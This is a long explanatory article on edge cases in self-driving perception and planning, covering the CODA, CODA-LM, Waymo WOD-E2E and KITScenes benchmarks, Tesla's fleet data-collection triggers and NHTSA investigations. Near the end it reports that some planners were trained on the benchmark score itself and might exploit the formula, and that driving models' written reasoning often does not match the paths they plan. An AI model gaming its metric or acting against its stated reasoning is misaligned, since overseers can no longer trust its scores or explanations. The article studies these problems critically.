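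Some of the drop has other causes. The datasets differ in cameras, cities and countries. The ONCE search also kept only objects that one detector had failed to recognise as common ones, so detectors of a similar design were likely to struggle with them too. Comparing common and new classes within CODA at least keeps the cameras and streets the same, and the best detector still scored 27.5% on common classes and 9.7% on new ones. Object size might explain part of this gap, but on large objects alone the scores were 30.1% and 15.9%.

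Small objects were the hardest to detect. The best detector's average recall was 4.1% for small unusual objects, 8.3% for medium ones and 21.0% for large ones. Li and colleagues report recall for new classes only as a group. Since cones and barriers dominate the group, a detector could miss every dog and its reported recall would barely change.

ORE is an "open-world" detector, designed to label unfamiliar objects "unknown" instead of ignoring them. It found a few objects that an ordinary detector missed, but its average recall on new classes was only 3.4%. Even this figure may overstate its performance, because the paper's appendix lists all of CODA among the data used to tune how ORE separates known from unknown.

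### Vision-language models on CODA-LM

These results describe the detectors of 2022. Researchers have since also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words and so need no fixed list of classes. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) built the CODA-LM benchmark from 9,768 scenes in an enlarged version of CODA. A model has to describe everything in the scene that affects driving, describe an unusual object inside a red rectangle, and advise the driver. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, drafted the reference answers, and people corrected them. GPT-4 then scored each model's answers from 1 to 10 against the references, people checked the scores, and the researchers multiplied them by ten.

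GPT-4V scored 57.5 for describing scenes, 56.3 for describing the object in the rectangle and 63.3 for driving advice. The best scores among open models not trained on CODA-LM were 41.1, 61.5 and 48.5. GPT-4V may have scored higher on scenes and advice partly because it helped draft the references, especially since the judge deducted marks when a scene description mentioned things that the reference did not.

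These scores are not comparable with the detectors' recall because the red rectangle gives the model the object's location, which the detectors failed to find. Open-vocabulary detectors, which search an image for whatever a text prompt names, perform a task closer to the original, but someone still has to think of including an unusual object, such as a runaway tyre, in the prompt.

*SafeDriveRAG* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, July 2025) generated 69,000 new questions from CODA-LM's images and tested five open models on them. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, to suit cars' limited computing power. They averaged 45.0%, and 8.8 points more when they could look up passages from traffic laws and driving guides. The score combines multiple-choice results with a measure of how closely free answers resemble a reference answer, so 45% is not the share of questions answered correctly. Larger or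 newer models may do much better.

### Does training on unusual objects close the gap?

A low score on CODA shows that the training datasets contained few or no labelled examples of these kinds of object, but it does not show that adding such examples would close the performance gap.

Chen and colleagues tested this for vision-language models by further training an open model, LLaVA-1.5, on CODA-LM's data. On 200 test images, its score rose from 15.8 to 53.4 for scene descriptions and from 29.2 to 60.8 for driving advice. The finished model, CODA-VLM, also processes images at higher resolution. It scored 77.7 on the objects in rectangles, about 21 points above GPT-4V.

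These are large gains, but the test images came from the same collection as the training images and contained the same classes of object. The training answers also showed the model what a reference answer looks like and which details to mention, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising unusual objects. Chen and colleagues describe the training and test sets only by the number of images in each, so frames from one drive may be in both. The experiment is good evidence that more examples help with the same kinds of object. To find out whether training on cones and barriers also helps with dogs, researchers would have to leave dogs out of the training set and test on them.

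For object detectors, the evidence is weaker and less encouraging. Li and colleagues tried two methods designed to learn from very few examples, giving them one example of each of the 34 classes. Over five runs, average recall ignoring labels was 4.2% for one method and 4.5% for the other, lower than the score of any detector in the table. The researchers gave no scores for the same models before this training, and one example per class is too few to show what a few hundred would do. They also found that detectors trained on BDD100K did best on new classes, which they attributed to its longer list of labelled classes, but the three training datasets differ in many other ways.

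### Real scenes compared with staged and pasted obstacles

The objects in CODA were on or near the road by chance, so the researchers could not choose the object, its distance or the weather. For other benchmarks, researchers put the objects there deliberately. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 datasets of both types.

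*Lost and Found* (2016) contains recordings of 42 types of object that researchers placed on roads, in car parks and on industrial sites around Stuttgart. This let them choose each object and its position while keeping the light and shadows real. But they could not safely stage dangerous traffic situations, such as a tyre bouncing towards a car at motorway speed.

*Fishyscapes* (2019) combines part of *Lost and Found* with images made by pasting objects into scenes from Cityscapes, a standard dataset of German streets. Many of the pasted objects come from a general collection of photographs. Pasting takes little work and gives exact outlines, but the collection includes aeroplanes, boats and sofas, and the result can look unnatural. A model might also detect signs of editing instead of the unusual object. To check for this, the makers altered the background images and pasted in some ordinary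 objects too. If a method flags these ordinary objects as unusual, it is reacting to the editing.

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) has two parts. The first has 100 test images from the web, with objects such as elephants, pianos and tents. The objects are real and varied, but some are in the sky and pose no hazard to a car. The second has 327 daytime test images of obstacles on roads in Germany and Switzerland, and 55 more taken at night or in snow.

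All three benchmarks define "unusual" mainly as outside the 19 Cityscapes evaluation classes. They are useful for comparing methods on chosen obstacles, but their makers chose how often each obstacle appears, so they can't be used to estimate how often a car would meet it. CODA is closer to real traffic in this respect, although its automatic search distorts the frequencies. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, however, most of the unusual objects in most parts of CODA are at the side of the road and have little to do with the car's path, even though Li and colleagues required them to block it. Staged obstacles avoid this problem. Generated benchmarks such as ExceptionDrive can depict situations too dangerous to stage.

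### Defining an edge case by the training data

All these benchmarks contain a fixed list of unusual things. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann argued in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (October 2025) that whether something is an edge case depends on the model's training data. Let P_D(x, y) be the distribution of images x and labels y in the training data D. A new example is an edge case if P_D(x, y) ≈ 0. It may show an unfamiliar object in a familiar scene, or familiar objects in an image that looks different overall, as in fog. The researchers point out that an earlier definition counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though some automated cars from BMW and Daimler drive themselves only in traffic jams.

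BDD100K labels some objects that CODA counts as novel, so those objects are less novel to a detector trained on BDD100K than to one trained on SODA10M.

Under this definition, an example stops being an edge case once developers add it to the training data, whether or not the model has learned to handle it. A car whose model trained on a few pictures of horses may still hit a horse, so in the usual sense the horse remains an edge case until tests show otherwise. Schmidt and colleagues accept that the definition also leaves out some dangers, such as a child hidden behind a parked car, because the image does not contain the information the car needs.

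Taken literally, the definition would make every new photograph an edge case, since a finite set of images gives zero probability to any image outside it. Schmidt and colleagues therefore compare whole images by their average activations in a neural network, so the result depends on the network. In one experiment, they added artificial fog to Cityscapes images. Their method rated a foggy image as less familiar than a clear one 68% of the time in the lightest fog and 98.5% of the time in the thickest. One model's score for outlining objects fell from 75.8% in the lightest fog to 68.5% in the thickest. The model did worse on images further from its training data, which supports the approach, but the experiment covers only three levels of fog.

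If Schmidt and colleagues are right, a fixed benchmark stops testing edge cases once developers train on it. It can still show whether a system handles the kinds of object it has trained on, as CODA-LM does for CODA-VLM. Makers can keep a benchmark useful for testing edge cases for longer by keeping its labels secret. SSLAD (2022), a competition based on CODA, allowed each entrant ten attempts at the test set, which limited how far they could adjust a detector to it. The official CODA website has offered that test set with its labels since February 2024, so anyone reporting a score on it now should also report whether the system trained on those images or similar ones.

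## Tesla: requesting examples from customers' cars

CODA could include only unusual objects that cars had already filmed. Tesla can request new recordings because its customers drive millions of cars with cameras. Its engineers can send those cars a small program that checks for one kind of scene and uploads examples. Outsiders know about this process mainly from Tesla's talks and patents, and about the failures that remain mainly from US regulators.

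### The collection loop

The loop has seven steps:

1. Engineers notice a failure, for example that the driving network loses track of other cars at tunnel exits.
2. They write a rule or train a small classifier as a trigger for similar moments.
3. Tesla sends the trigger to customers' cars over a wireless connection.
4. The cars upload clips that set it off.
5. Software and people label the clips.
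6. Engineers retrain the network and install it in cars in *shadow mode*. It runs silently beside the live system and has no control over the car.
7. Moments when the new network disagrees with the live system, another sensor or the driver become the starting point for the next round.

Karpathy's *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (2025) is the most detailed public description of the trigger. Tesla applied for this patent in 2019 and received it in Europe in 2025. Suppose engineers want more pictures of tunnel exits. They collect a small set of examples, perhaps 100 or 1,000, along with pictures of other things. They run these through the network already installed in the cars and record the output of an intermediate layer, such as the second to last. This output is a list of numbers, h(x), that summarises what the network has extracted from an image x. The engineers then train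 a classifier on these lists. In its simplest form, it calculates a score s = w·h(x) + b, where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and the car keeps the image if s is above a threshold such as 0.5.

The car's network already calculates h(x), so the trigger adds very little computation. Karpathy describes cars that store up to 100 such classifiers and run 20 to 40 at a time. Engineers can also attach conditions to a trigger, such as saving at most one clip every 30 minutes to reduce duplicates, or saving tunnel clips only at dawn and dusk. The car sends details such as its speed and location with the clip, and people discard the uploads that don't show a tunnel exit. The patent describes what such a system could do, and Tesla may not run it in exactly this form.

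A classifier trained on only 100 tyres may miss the next one because it lies at a different angle. Karpathy's remedy is for the server to find places where several cars have recorded and sent clips, then have every car that passes upload a clip too, whatever score its classifier gives. This works only if the hazard is still there when the next car arrives.

A second limitation follows from the formula. If the network produces nearly the same h(x) for two scenes, no choice of w can separate them, so this kind of trigger is least useful for objects that the network fails to distinguish from their background.

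### Seven rounds to replace the radar

At a June 2021 workshop of CVPR, a computer vision conference, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company trained a network to estimate the distance, speed and acceleration of other vehicles from eight cameras. Tesla needed this because it had started building cars without radar. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), the team trained a network on an initial dataset, ran it in shadow mode in customers' cars, and compared its output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour.

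The team wrote 221 triggers by hand, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*. Some fired when two cameras, or a camera and the radar, gave inconsistent results. Others detected particular scenes, such as entering or leaving a tunnel, or a car with objects on its roof. The engineers corrected the labels in the clips that came back, added similar clips to the dataset, turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions, and retrained. They completed this cycle seven times, and developing the triggers took four months.

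By Tesla's count, the finished dataset contained 1 million ten-second clips and 6 billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. That is about 2,800 hours of driving, roughly a third of the largest dataset in the NVIDIA scaling study, although Tesla selected its clips for difficulty. The 6 billion labels probably include many repeats of the same objects. NVIDIA, which supplied the processors for training, gives the recording speed as 36 frames per second, or 360 frames per clip. If the software labelled every frame, that is about 17 objects per frame, and a car that stayed in view for a whole clip would have been counted 360 times.

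None of these totals measures coverage. One million clips from 221 triggers average about 4,500 clips per trigger, but some triggers could have produced 100,000 and others 20. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes an earlier example of Karpathy's, in which a request to the fleet brought in tens of thousands of new pictures of stop signs, but that total doesn't measure coverage either.

Karpathy reported that the camera system had become a hundred times better than the radar, and that it had higher precision and recall than Tesla's older system, which combined the two. Tesla ran the comparison itself. Karpathy also showed videos in which the network kept tracking vehicles through dust and clouds of snow.

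An audience member asked whether software could write the triggers. Karpathy thought this would be very difficult, because general triggers would not represent the actual errors well, and a person first has to work out that tunnels are a problem. If he is right, the triggers for particular scenes cover only problems that Tesla's engineers had already thought of.

### Labelling with later frames

Six billion boxes were too many to draw by hand, so software made most of the labels. It can use much larger models than the network in the car because it doesn't have to produce an answer while the car is moving. Unlike the car's network, it can also use data recorded after the moment being labeled.

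Suppose a car 40 metres ahead disappears into a cloud of snow and reappears two seconds later, 44 metres ahead. The live network has to estimate the distance while the car is hidden. The labelling software can use the frames from before and after the gap, so it can label the hidden car as about 42 metres away at the midpoint and moving away at 2 metres per second. Retraining on these labels teaches the network to make a good estimate from the earlier frames alone. In 2021, Tesla's software checked its labels against radar, and people corrected the remaining errors. Karpathy did not say how much work the people did.

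At a Tesla event two months later, engineers described clips of 45 to 60 seconds that contain video, position and motion data. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla’s Autopilot Team Refines An Unfathomable Amount Of Data* (2021) reports that the clips came from both customers' cars and Tesla's own engineering cars. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla’s AI Day* (2021) reports that the software could also combine trips by different cars along the same road to label fixed features such as walls and barriers. Other developers use the same principle. Motional, a robotaxi company, argues in *Technically Speaking Offline Perception* that removing the need for instant answers can greatly improve detection.

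Hindsight helps only if at least one frame shows the right answer. If the labelling software mistakes a pale trailer for the sky in every frame, the network learns the same mistake unless a person or another sensor catches it. Clips that end in a crash may also have few later frames.

### Does a large fleet give coverage?

Tesla wrote in a post on X that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, and that its fleet covers this distance every 3.5 minutes. It concluded that its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter", however rare. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quotes the post in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

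If the mileage is right, the fleet drives about 75 billion miles a year, including miles driven by people. It would take about six weeks to drive the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to estimate a death rate. Within a year, by the rule of three, it has a 95% chance of encountering an event that happens once in 25 billion miles. No fleet of test cars drives nearly as much, so Tesla's argument is sound on this point.

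But these encounters help only if a trigger detects them. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would occur about 750 times a year across the fleet, and a trigger that catches a tenth of these would yield 75 clips. If the tail is heavy, as Koopman suspects, engineers would need a great many triggers.

*From Big Data to Fast Data*, by Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), distinguishes triggers that apply a rule to raw signals, triggers that look for a recognisable thing, and triggers that respond to an error or disagreement. A trigger can look for a thing only if someone has already named it or collected an example. A new kind of failure can therefore reach Tesla only through a general signal, such as hard braking, a driver taking over, or a disagreement in shadow mode. If the old and new networks make the same mistake and the driver does nothing, there is no disagreement to record.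 This may well happen, because successive networks share much of their training data. Tesla also removed the radar, so disagreements between radar and camera are no longer available as a signal.

Crash data show how often the driver's signal can be missing. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older system for steering within a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead. In 82% of the 135 incidents for which NHTSA could establish the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact.

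These percentages come only from crashes, so they overstate the problem. Attentive drivers prevent many crashes by taking over, and the car can report each takeover. This also means Tesla gets the least warning about the failures that matter most, those in which nobody intervened. Cars without drivers will have no takeovers to report. In September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no brake pedal or steering wheel, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

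A crash is a signal, but Tesla does not always receive it. To send it, the car needs a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, and Tesla mostly gets crash data only when an airbag or a similar explosive device has gone off. Airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged, some of them severe, for which Tesla had received no report over its data link.

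### What regulators found

The investigation most relevant to data collection concerns FSD, which also drives on city streets but requires a person to supervise it. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either failed to detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in all of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's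 opening document (2026).

NHTSA describes glare and fog as relatively common, and the fleet must drive through them every day, so they are not edge cases in the usual sense. A lack of encounters with them is therefore unlikely to explain these crashes. Part of the difficulty may be that the car ahead does not appear in an image washed out by the sun, so a network cannot learn to find it there from more labels. More examples could still teach the software to recognise when the view is bad and warn the driver, which is the function that failed.

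The case also shows delays at the start of the loop. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to its visibility check the following day, seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. If Tesla couldn't reliably find crashes of a known kind in its data, it is doubtful that the data can show how many unknown kinds remain.

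In an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed that "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera signals, eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had installed this or in which cars. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

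NHTSA has found a similar weakness at low speed. It investigated a remote parking feature and counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, Electrek reports. Almost all the crashes were minor and nobody was hurt. Engadget's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla's remote parking crashes* reports that in two incidents, snow covered some of the cameras and the software did not detect it. Tesla has since updated the camera checks, and NHTSA closed the case in April 2026.

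### Evidence of improvement

The closest thing to independent evidence that Tesla can repair a weakness concerns "phantom braking", in which a car slows sharply on an open road. Owners' complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch to cameras alone. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, but did not rule out a defect.

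A fall this large probably reflects some real improvement, but it doesn't measure coverage. Complaints also rose and fell with publicity, the counts aren't adjusted for miles driven, and NHTSA does not report whether the updates used new training data or just changed a threshold. Phantom braking is the kind of failure the loop should handle best, because drivers noticed it at once and usually pressed the accelerator to override it, which a trigger can easily detect. NHTSA believes drivers in the glare and fog crashes may not have known that anything was wrong.

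To show that requesting examples from customers' cars improves coverage, Tesla would need to publish error rates for particular conditions before and after a round of collection, using test clips that its engineers had not used to fix errors. It would also need to estimate how many relevant events its triggers miss, for example by having people check a random sample of ordinary driving. In July 2026, NHTSA requested some of this information, with a deadline of 12 August. It asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test sets for Tesla's visibility checks, when Tesla expanded those sets, and how often the checks were right and wrong.

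Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential, and the public versions of crash reports already leave out a lot of information. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly engaged, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

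## Waymo: selecting rare scenes from 6.4 million miles of driving

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, records its drives first and searches them afterwards, whereas Tesla's engineers choose what to save while customers' cars are on the road. Waymo's engineers can therefore look for a new kind of scene in old recordings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the search used to build the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving. An *end-to-end* model plans a car's path directly from sensor data, instead of using separate programs for detection, prediction and planning.

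The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, which add up to about 22 hours, although Xu and colleagues give the total as about 12 hours. Every segment has images from eight cameras, the car's recent movements and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. The examples in Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 miles per hour.

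### From driving logs to 11 clusters

Waymo's software automatically labels its driving logs with a map, the positions of other road users and predictions of where they will go. Xu and colleagues searched the logs using both rules applied to these labels and language models that accept images. They sorted the results into 11 clusters: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, manoeuvres on multi-lane roads, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, cut-ins, foreign objects, special vehicles, a hand-picked group called "Spotlight", and others.

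One rule for the cyclist cluster matches scenes where a cyclist loses control near the car, and one for cut-ins matches scenes where an oncoming vehicle crosses the car's path. Xu and colleagues describe the rules only in words, without distances or speeds, so outsiders can't repeat the search exactly.

They tried the search on a recent set of logs, and human reviewers then removed scenes that did not belong:

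| Stage | Miles | Share of all miles |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Selected by the automatic search | 6,888 | 6,888 / 6,391,012 = 0.108% |
| Kept by reviewers (about 30%) | 0.30 × 6,888 = about 2,066 | 2,066 / 6,391,012 = 0.032% |

This was a trial of the method, and Xu and colleagues do not state that the published segments came from these logs. They round the result to "less than 0.03%". Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a competition based on the dataset, gives less than 0.003%, which is inconsistent with the mileages.

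### How rare the scenes are

The 0.03% is the share of miles for all the clusters together. If the selected miles consist of 20-second segments driven at 25 miles per hour, each segment covers about 0.14 miles, so 2,066 miles is about 15,000 segments, or one for every 430 miles driven. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter about 28 such segments in that time. That rate fits some of the selection rules, such as merging on a freeway and complex interactions at a stop sign. Other events, such as a cyclist losing control, must be much rarer than the combined rate.

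For separate evidence, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, score the rarity of scenes from their test set and from other end-to-end datasets from 0 to 100. The model received front-camera images and a prompt that described four levels of rarity. The highest-scoring tenth of Waymo's scenes averaged about 93. Waymo's average was well above the other datasets' at every cut-off, including when whole datasets were compared.

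This is reasonable evidence that Waymo's scenes look more unusual than those in standard datasets. It is weak evidence of how often they happen, because the prompt defined rarity partly by complexity and risk, and a busy junction can be complex and risky every day. Waymo had also used Gemini to find some of the scenes, so the scores may partly reflect the same family of models both selecting and rating them. Xu and colleagues do not report human ratings for comparison. The number of times each cluster occurs per million miles would be more informative than the scores or the single total.

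### What predefined clusters can miss

The reviewers' 30% is the share of selected miles that were worth keeping, so it doesn't show how many rare scenes the search missed in the other 6.38 million miles. To estimate that, reviewers would have to watch a random sample of the rejected recordings. If they watched 10,000 clips of 20 seconds each (about 56 hours) and found no missed scenes, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that missed scenes make up less than 0.03% of the rejected driving. But the search found only about that much rare driving, so it could still have missed half of all the rare scenes. Showing that it missed less than about a tenth would take 100,000 clips with no missed scenes, or about 560 hours.

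The rules also depend on the automatic labels. A rule about cyclists works only if the labelling software has recognised a cyclist. The search is therefore most likely to miss scenes in which Waymo's software fails to recognise something, and these are among the most useful scenes to collect. For example, the software might label Koopman's road worker with a movable stop sign as an ordinary pedestrian.

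Even with perfect labels, a rule finds only the kinds of scenes its author thought to include. The published rules for special vehicles cover emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over. None of the rules mentions a stopped school bus, a situation that Waymo's cars mishandled in Austin. But these rules are for a public research dataset, and Waymo may search for much more in its own development work.

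The Spotlight cluster partly makes up for these limits. Waymo's staff used Gemini to search the database for specific unusual objects, then selected challenging scenes by hand. This search can find objects that have no class in the labelling software, but somebody has to think of each object and describe it in words, so Spotlight mainly extends the list of known kinds of edge case. The "others" cluster holds scenes that fit nowhere else, but Xu and colleagues give no rule for finding them.

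A fixed rule does not account for how many similar scenes the developers already have, so it keeps selecting construction zones after the thousandth one. Reis and colleagues describe an alternative called a *dataset-specific trigger*, which scores each new scene against the existing dataset, for example by its distance to the most similar scenes already collected. The thousandth construction zone would then score low, and a scene that matched no cluster could score high. But many unfamiliar scenes are harmless, so people would still need to review them.

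### Rating several possible paths

The usual way to score a planned path is by its *average distance error*, the average distance between the planned positions and the recorded car's positions. This works poorly in an emergency, when there may be several good responses. Suppose the recorded driver steered two metres to the left of a box in the lane. A plan that steers two metres to the right also avoids the box, but it is four metres from the recorded path. A plan that drives straight into the box is only two metres away, so it gets the better score.

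Checking plans for collisions is hard because it requires exact positions for everything in the scene. Xu and colleagues point out that those positions are difficult to label for something like a flock of birds. The usual collision-based scores also penalise a car for leaving the road, which is sometimes the safest thing to do.

Waymo therefore had people rate several paths for each scene. Labellers first watched the whole recording and chose the moment when the car had to make a decision. They had to pick the earliest frame in which the event was visible and the car had already started to respond. Xu and colleagues intended this rule to avoid bias from the car's earlier movements, but it may give away part of the answer, since models receive the car's recent speed and acceleration.

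A motion-prediction model then generated up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software grouped the paths by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and picked a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters chose three of these, including at least one good response, and scored each from 0 to 10. The raters could see what other road users did next. They started each path at 10 points and deducted 2 for a safety, legal or reaction-time violation and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more when a path had several faults.

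On this scale, one safety violation deducts as many points as two minor faults. A path whose only fault is a near miss would score 8 and count as safe, because Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe path. The raters may have been stricter than the written scale.

### Calculating the Rater Feedback Score

The Rater Feedback Score compares a model's plan with the three rated paths after three seconds and after five. On the competition page, Waymo defines it from the rating s of the closest path. Around that path is a *trust region*, a rectangle that extends a distance τ_long ahead and behind and τ_lat to each side. If the plan is Δ_long ahead or behind and Δ_lat to the side, then

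d = max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

A plan inside the region has d ≤ 1 and gets the full rating. Outside it, the score falls quickly, and Waymo gives 4 points to plans far from all three paths. At 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, the region extends 4 metres lengthways and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 metres lengthways and 1.8 metres sideways after five. At walking pace these distances are halved. The formula in the paper differs slightly because it takes the highest score from any of the three paths, which can change the result when a plan lies between two of them.

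Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a box. Raters give 10 to a path that brakes to a stop, 7 to one that steers around the box and 4 to one that carries on. A model's path brakes a little late. After three seconds it is 2 metres ahead of the top-rated path, which is inside the region, so it gets 10. After five seconds it is 9 metres ahead, so d = 9 / 7.2 = 1.25 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.25, or about 5.6. The average of the two scores is 7.8. Waymo averages these results within each cluster and then over the 11 clusters.

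The calculation does not include the position of the box. If the best path stops 5 metres in front of the box, a plan that stops 7 metres further on hits it, but is still inside the region after five seconds and scores 10. The score also cannot fall below 4. Xu and colleagues show a model that scores 4 after turning right when all three rated paths turn left. A plan that hit a pedestrian would also score 4 if it was far from the rated paths, so a wrong turn and a serious accident can get the same score.

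*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) gives examples of plans from three strong planning models that each received a perfect score of 10. In one, the recorded driver yielded to a cyclist, but neither the plan nor the path that raters had given a 10 did. In another, the plan headed for the edge of the road. The examples were selected, so they show that the score can miss dangers but not how often it does.

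Waymo's evidence for the score comes from a simulator. In a supplement, *WOD-E2E* (2026), the researchers made a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it. They checked which path did best on collisions, progress and staying on the road. The Rater Feedback Score picked the same path in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for average distance error. This large advantage supports using human ratings. But the experiment tested paths that people had rated directly, whereas the errors around the box arise when the formula applies one path's rating to a different path nearby.

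### Leaderboard results

Waymo divided the dataset into 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The test set includes some cities that do not appear in the other two. Teams see the first 12 seconds of each test segment, and Waymo keeps the remaining 8 seconds and the ratings secret. Teams can submit six times every 30 days, so over a year they could tune a model somewhat to the hidden test set. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

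Waymo's baseline is a version of Google's Gemini Flash that the researchers fine-tuned only on the training segments. It scored slightly below Swin-Trajectory, a small model that scored 7.543. The table gives results from *DriveMA* (2026), with distance errors over five seconds:

| Model | Overall score | Spotlight score | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 | 6.670 | 2.814 m |
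| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 6.944 | 2.958 m |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 6.414 | 2.891 m |
| UniPlan | 7.780 | 6.654 | 2.986 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 7.094 | 3.565 m |
| RAP | 8.043 | 7.204 | 2.646 m |

Every model scored 0.6 to 1.3 points lower on Spotlight than overall. The DriveMA model with 2 billion parameters also scored lower, with 7.251 on Spotlight and 8.060 overall. The gap suggests that searching for unusual objects by description found harder scenes than the fixed rules did, though raters may also have given lower ratings in these scenes.

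FROST-Drive has the largest distance error in the table but the second-highest overall score. *FROST-Drive* (2026) explains that the model was trained to maximise a version of the Rater Feedback Score. Poutine, the best model in Waymo's paper with a score of 7.986, was also trained using the score as a reward. This makes high scores harder to interpret, because a model can raise its score by driving better or by exploiting weaknesses in the formula, such as the size of the trust regions.

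Progress since then has been slow. A DriveMA model with 4 billion parameters reached 8.079, and in October 2026 *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reported 8.135, the highest score among published methods. Some gaps between models may be noise. If scores for single scenes have a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumed figure), the average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the 0.036 gap between RAP and the larger DriveMA model. Comparing models on the same scenes reduces the error, but developers would need to publish uncertainty ranges to show that gaps this small are real.

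### Whether training on the rare scenes helped

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a baseline model on the rare training segments, which raised its score on an internal test set of similar scenes from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Adding more cameras raised the score to 7.30, and generating several plans for each scene raised it to 7.39. The rare segments improved the score by 0.08 points, about as much as each of the other changes.

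The researchers ran this experiment to check that the score rewards sensible improvements, not to measure the value of rare data. They reported no comparison with fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary scenes, which would show whether rarity made the difference. They also reported no uncertainty range, no results by cluster and no test of whether ordinary driving got worse. The result is consistent with a small benefit from 2,037 rare segments but could also be noise. A company with millions of miles of recordings could collect many more examples of each kind, but the experiment does not show how much that would help.

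### KITScenes LongTail: planning one action and taking another

University researchers in Germany released a smaller dataset, KITScenes LongTail, in March 2026. It contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios: 500 for training, 100 for validation and 400 for testing. The researchers recorded them over two years around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*). They chose routes with many construction zones and intersections, and selected scenes with road closures, accidents and bad weather.

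To decide what else to include, they used nuScenes as a reference for ordinary driving. They ranked its scene types by frequency and treated those outside the most common 80% as long-tail. Night driving qualified because about 88% of nuScenes scenes take place in daylight. Overtaking at more than 100 km/h also qualified because the cars in nuScenes reach only about 60 km/h. Both are everyday situations on German roads, so these scenarios mostly test distribution shift from nuScenes. Waymo's selection is closer to the situations drivers rarely meet, though it also depends on Waymo's choice of clusters.

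Wagner and colleagues replaced Waymo's score with one that includes labelled examples of bad driving. For each scenario, they prepared three reference paths. A plan can get 10 points for staying close to the expert's path, 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, and 4 for a safe path that ignores the instruction. Driving off the road gets 1 and crashing gets 0. A plan that resembles a labelled crash therefore scores lower than a harmless wrong turn, and Waymo's floor doesn't guarantee this. A plan that matches none of the references still gets up to 3.5, so the score may not penalise a crash that nobody labelled.

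The main experiment tested whether models that write out their reasoning before planning a path then plan a path that matches it. The researchers used a small language model to extract four actions from each explanation and compared them with the driving model's path. The actions covered how the car should steer and change speed in the first three seconds, and again in the last two. Across ten driving models, all four actions matched in between 3% and 50% of scenarios. In a mismatch, a model might write that it will slow down and steer left around a closed lane, then plan a path that goes straight on at the same speed. Alpamayo 2, an NVIDIA driving model, produced the best paths of the ten, but they fully matched its explanations in only 14% of scenarios.

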